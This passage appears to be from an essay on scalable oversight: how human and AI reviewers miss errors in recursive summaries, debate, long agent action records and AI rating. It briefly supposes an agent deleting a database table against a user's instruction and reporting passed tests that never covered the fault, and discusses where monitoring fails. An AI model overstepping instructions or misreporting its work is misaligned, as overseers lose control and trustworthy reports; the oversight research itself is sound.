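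### One short piece at a time

Recursive summarisation, which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used for books, keeps every source short enough to reread. For the fire report, reviewers might check one-paragraph summaries of eight five-page sections, and a last reviewer would then check the final summary against those eight paragraphs. Some errors get through even if the reviewers do most of their work well:

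- *Inherited errors.* If the first reviewer misses a guard in a section summary, the second reviewer's source says that a guard raised the alarm. The second reviewer will then pass a final summary with the guard in it, and would have to mark down one that correctly named the cleaner.
- *Lost connections.* Only the staff list on page 3 shows that Mrs Hale, who raises the alarm on page 12, was a cleaner. If the first section's summary leaves out the list, a final summary that calls her a guard contradicts nothing the last reviewer can see.
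- *Later corrections.* Section two reports that a witness blamed the wiring, and section seven reports that the investigators ruled it out. Both section summaries could be faithful, but a final summary that drew only on the first would mislead.

Even a low error rate adds up over several sections. If each of eight section summaries has a 95% chance of being error-free, and errors in different sections are independent, all eight will be error-free only about 66% of the time. Many of the unfaithful claims about whole books in *FABLES* took more than one step of reasoning to refute, which suggests that problems spanning sections are common enough to matter.

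If each sentence of the final summary linked to the original pages, the last reviewer could check some of the sentences directly. This would catch the word "guard" if it had been wrongly carried over from an earlier summary, but a link to page 12 alone would not show that Mrs Hale was a cleaner.

Another approach breaks down only the points in dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes reducing a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. With the two fire summaries, the reviewer would need to check only who raised the alarm. This saves a lot of reading, but if both summaries mention a guard, nobody checks that detail because the summaries agree.

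Breaking up the work also doesn't guarantee that people will do each small check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates the risk that a check passes a false claim from the risk that the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these risks are 5% and 10%, a false claim gets through at most 15% of the time. Three independent checks would cut that limit to about 0.3%, but the checks aren't independent if all three reviewers search for "guard" and find the one at the gates.

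### Long records of an agent's work

An AI *agent* carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. To review its work, a person may have to read the user's instructions, hundreds of actions with their results, and the agent's account of what it did. An early instruction can determine whether a much later action was acceptable. If a user writes "don't touch the customer database" at step 12 and the agent deletes an old table from it at step 310, a reviewer who has forgotten the instruction may think the deletion was sensible tidying.

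People checked clauses in *LONGEVAL* at a pace of 41 seconds each. At that pace per step, a careful reading of a 400-step record would take about four and a half hours, and the reviewer would finish hours after reading the instruction at step 12.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly when agents work outside the reviewer's expertise or act faster than people can review them. One possible remedy is a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps instead of only the final result. The best evidence for these models comes from mathematics and code. They suit mathematics because individual steps often have checkable answers, which open-ended agent work often lacks. According to the paper, it is too early to rank this method against debate and other approaches for agents in real use.

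The 2026 experiments on human judges used much shorter material, but they suggest where reviewers of agents might go wrong. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues saw an answer first and then tended to find support for it. A reviewer who first reads an agent's claim that it fixed a fault and that all the tests passed may likewise confirm that the tests passed without asking whether any of them covered the fault. Reviewers should be less likely to overlook that question if they start by reading the user's request and listing what would count as success.

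The voting results from Carro and colleagues suggest that several independent judges would do better than one, but their judges all read the same short debate. Having several people each read 400 steps multiplies the work. Dividing the record between them has the same problem as recursive summarisation, because one person reads the instruction at step 12 and another reads the deletion at step 310.

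A simple aid would keep the user's instructions on screen next to every step. An AI could go further by quoting, for each instruction, the actions in the record that might conflict with it. The reviewer would no longer have to remember the database for four hours, but they would depend on the AI to include the deletion. Somebody would still have to read a few records in full to measure how often the AI leaves out a relevant action.

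### Replacing human raters with AI raters

An AI rater can consult the whole fire report for every claim it checks, so it doesn't have to rely on what it remembers from an hour ago. Checking every clause also takes it little effort. This makes AI raters a natural solution to the memory errors that are likely in this kind of review.

In the experiments above, AI raters beat ordinary human raters on some tasks, even though the models are now old. Jain and colleagues' AI rater beat individual raters by more than 12 points in their first experiment. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judges did about as well as people after a debate, and reached 78.5% accuracy when given personas modelled on the participants. But in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, people were right 88% of the time after debates, while the best AI judges were right about 76% of the time.

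In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, two of the newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered about 85% of the questions correctly without help. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though that fall could have been chance. A method that helps human judges may therefore do little for an AI judge, or make it less accurate.

A model that can reread a source may still not use it properly. Some of the AI judges Wu tested accepted a false account of their own choice while the true one was still in the conversation. Carro and colleagues found that a model's instructions can also bias its judgement. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a topic, it chose the right answer to a related question only 13% of the time, and 8% after a debate. A mistaken assumption in a developer's instructions to an AI rater could affect every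 label in the same direction, much as a shared expectation of guards affects human reviewers.

Adding more AI raters may not fix this. In the same study, panels of seven AI judges were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model, which are likely to share mistakes.

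Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better overall. First, people may still be better at some cases, or harder to fool in some ways. Second, people's values change, and an AI can't work out what they want in a new situation without consulting them. Third, developers can't fully trust AI raters without better ways to supervise them. The second reason is the most lasting, but it matters little for the question of who raised the alarm, because the answer is in the report and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The case for using human raters to judge faithfulness depends on whether they catch errors that the AI misses.

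Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure will miss some of those errors. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their AI rater was wrong on about 110 of the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, and on about 125 of the other 1,638. So more than half of its mistakes were on sentences that the combined system never sent to a person.

To find such mistakes, a developer also has to check a random sample of the confident verdicts. At this case's error rate of about 8%, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 mistakes, enough to estimate the overall rate. But the sample could easily miss a rare kind of error, so it would make sense to add deliberately difficult cases, such as summaries that replace an unusual detail with an expected one.

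People doing this checking need the source open, and should preferably find the relevant passage before they see the AI's verdict. Otherwise they will judge the AI against their own memory. If an AI rater marks Summary B as unfaithful and the auditor also remembers a guard, the developer will record the verdict as an AI error and may retrain the AI to accept the guard.
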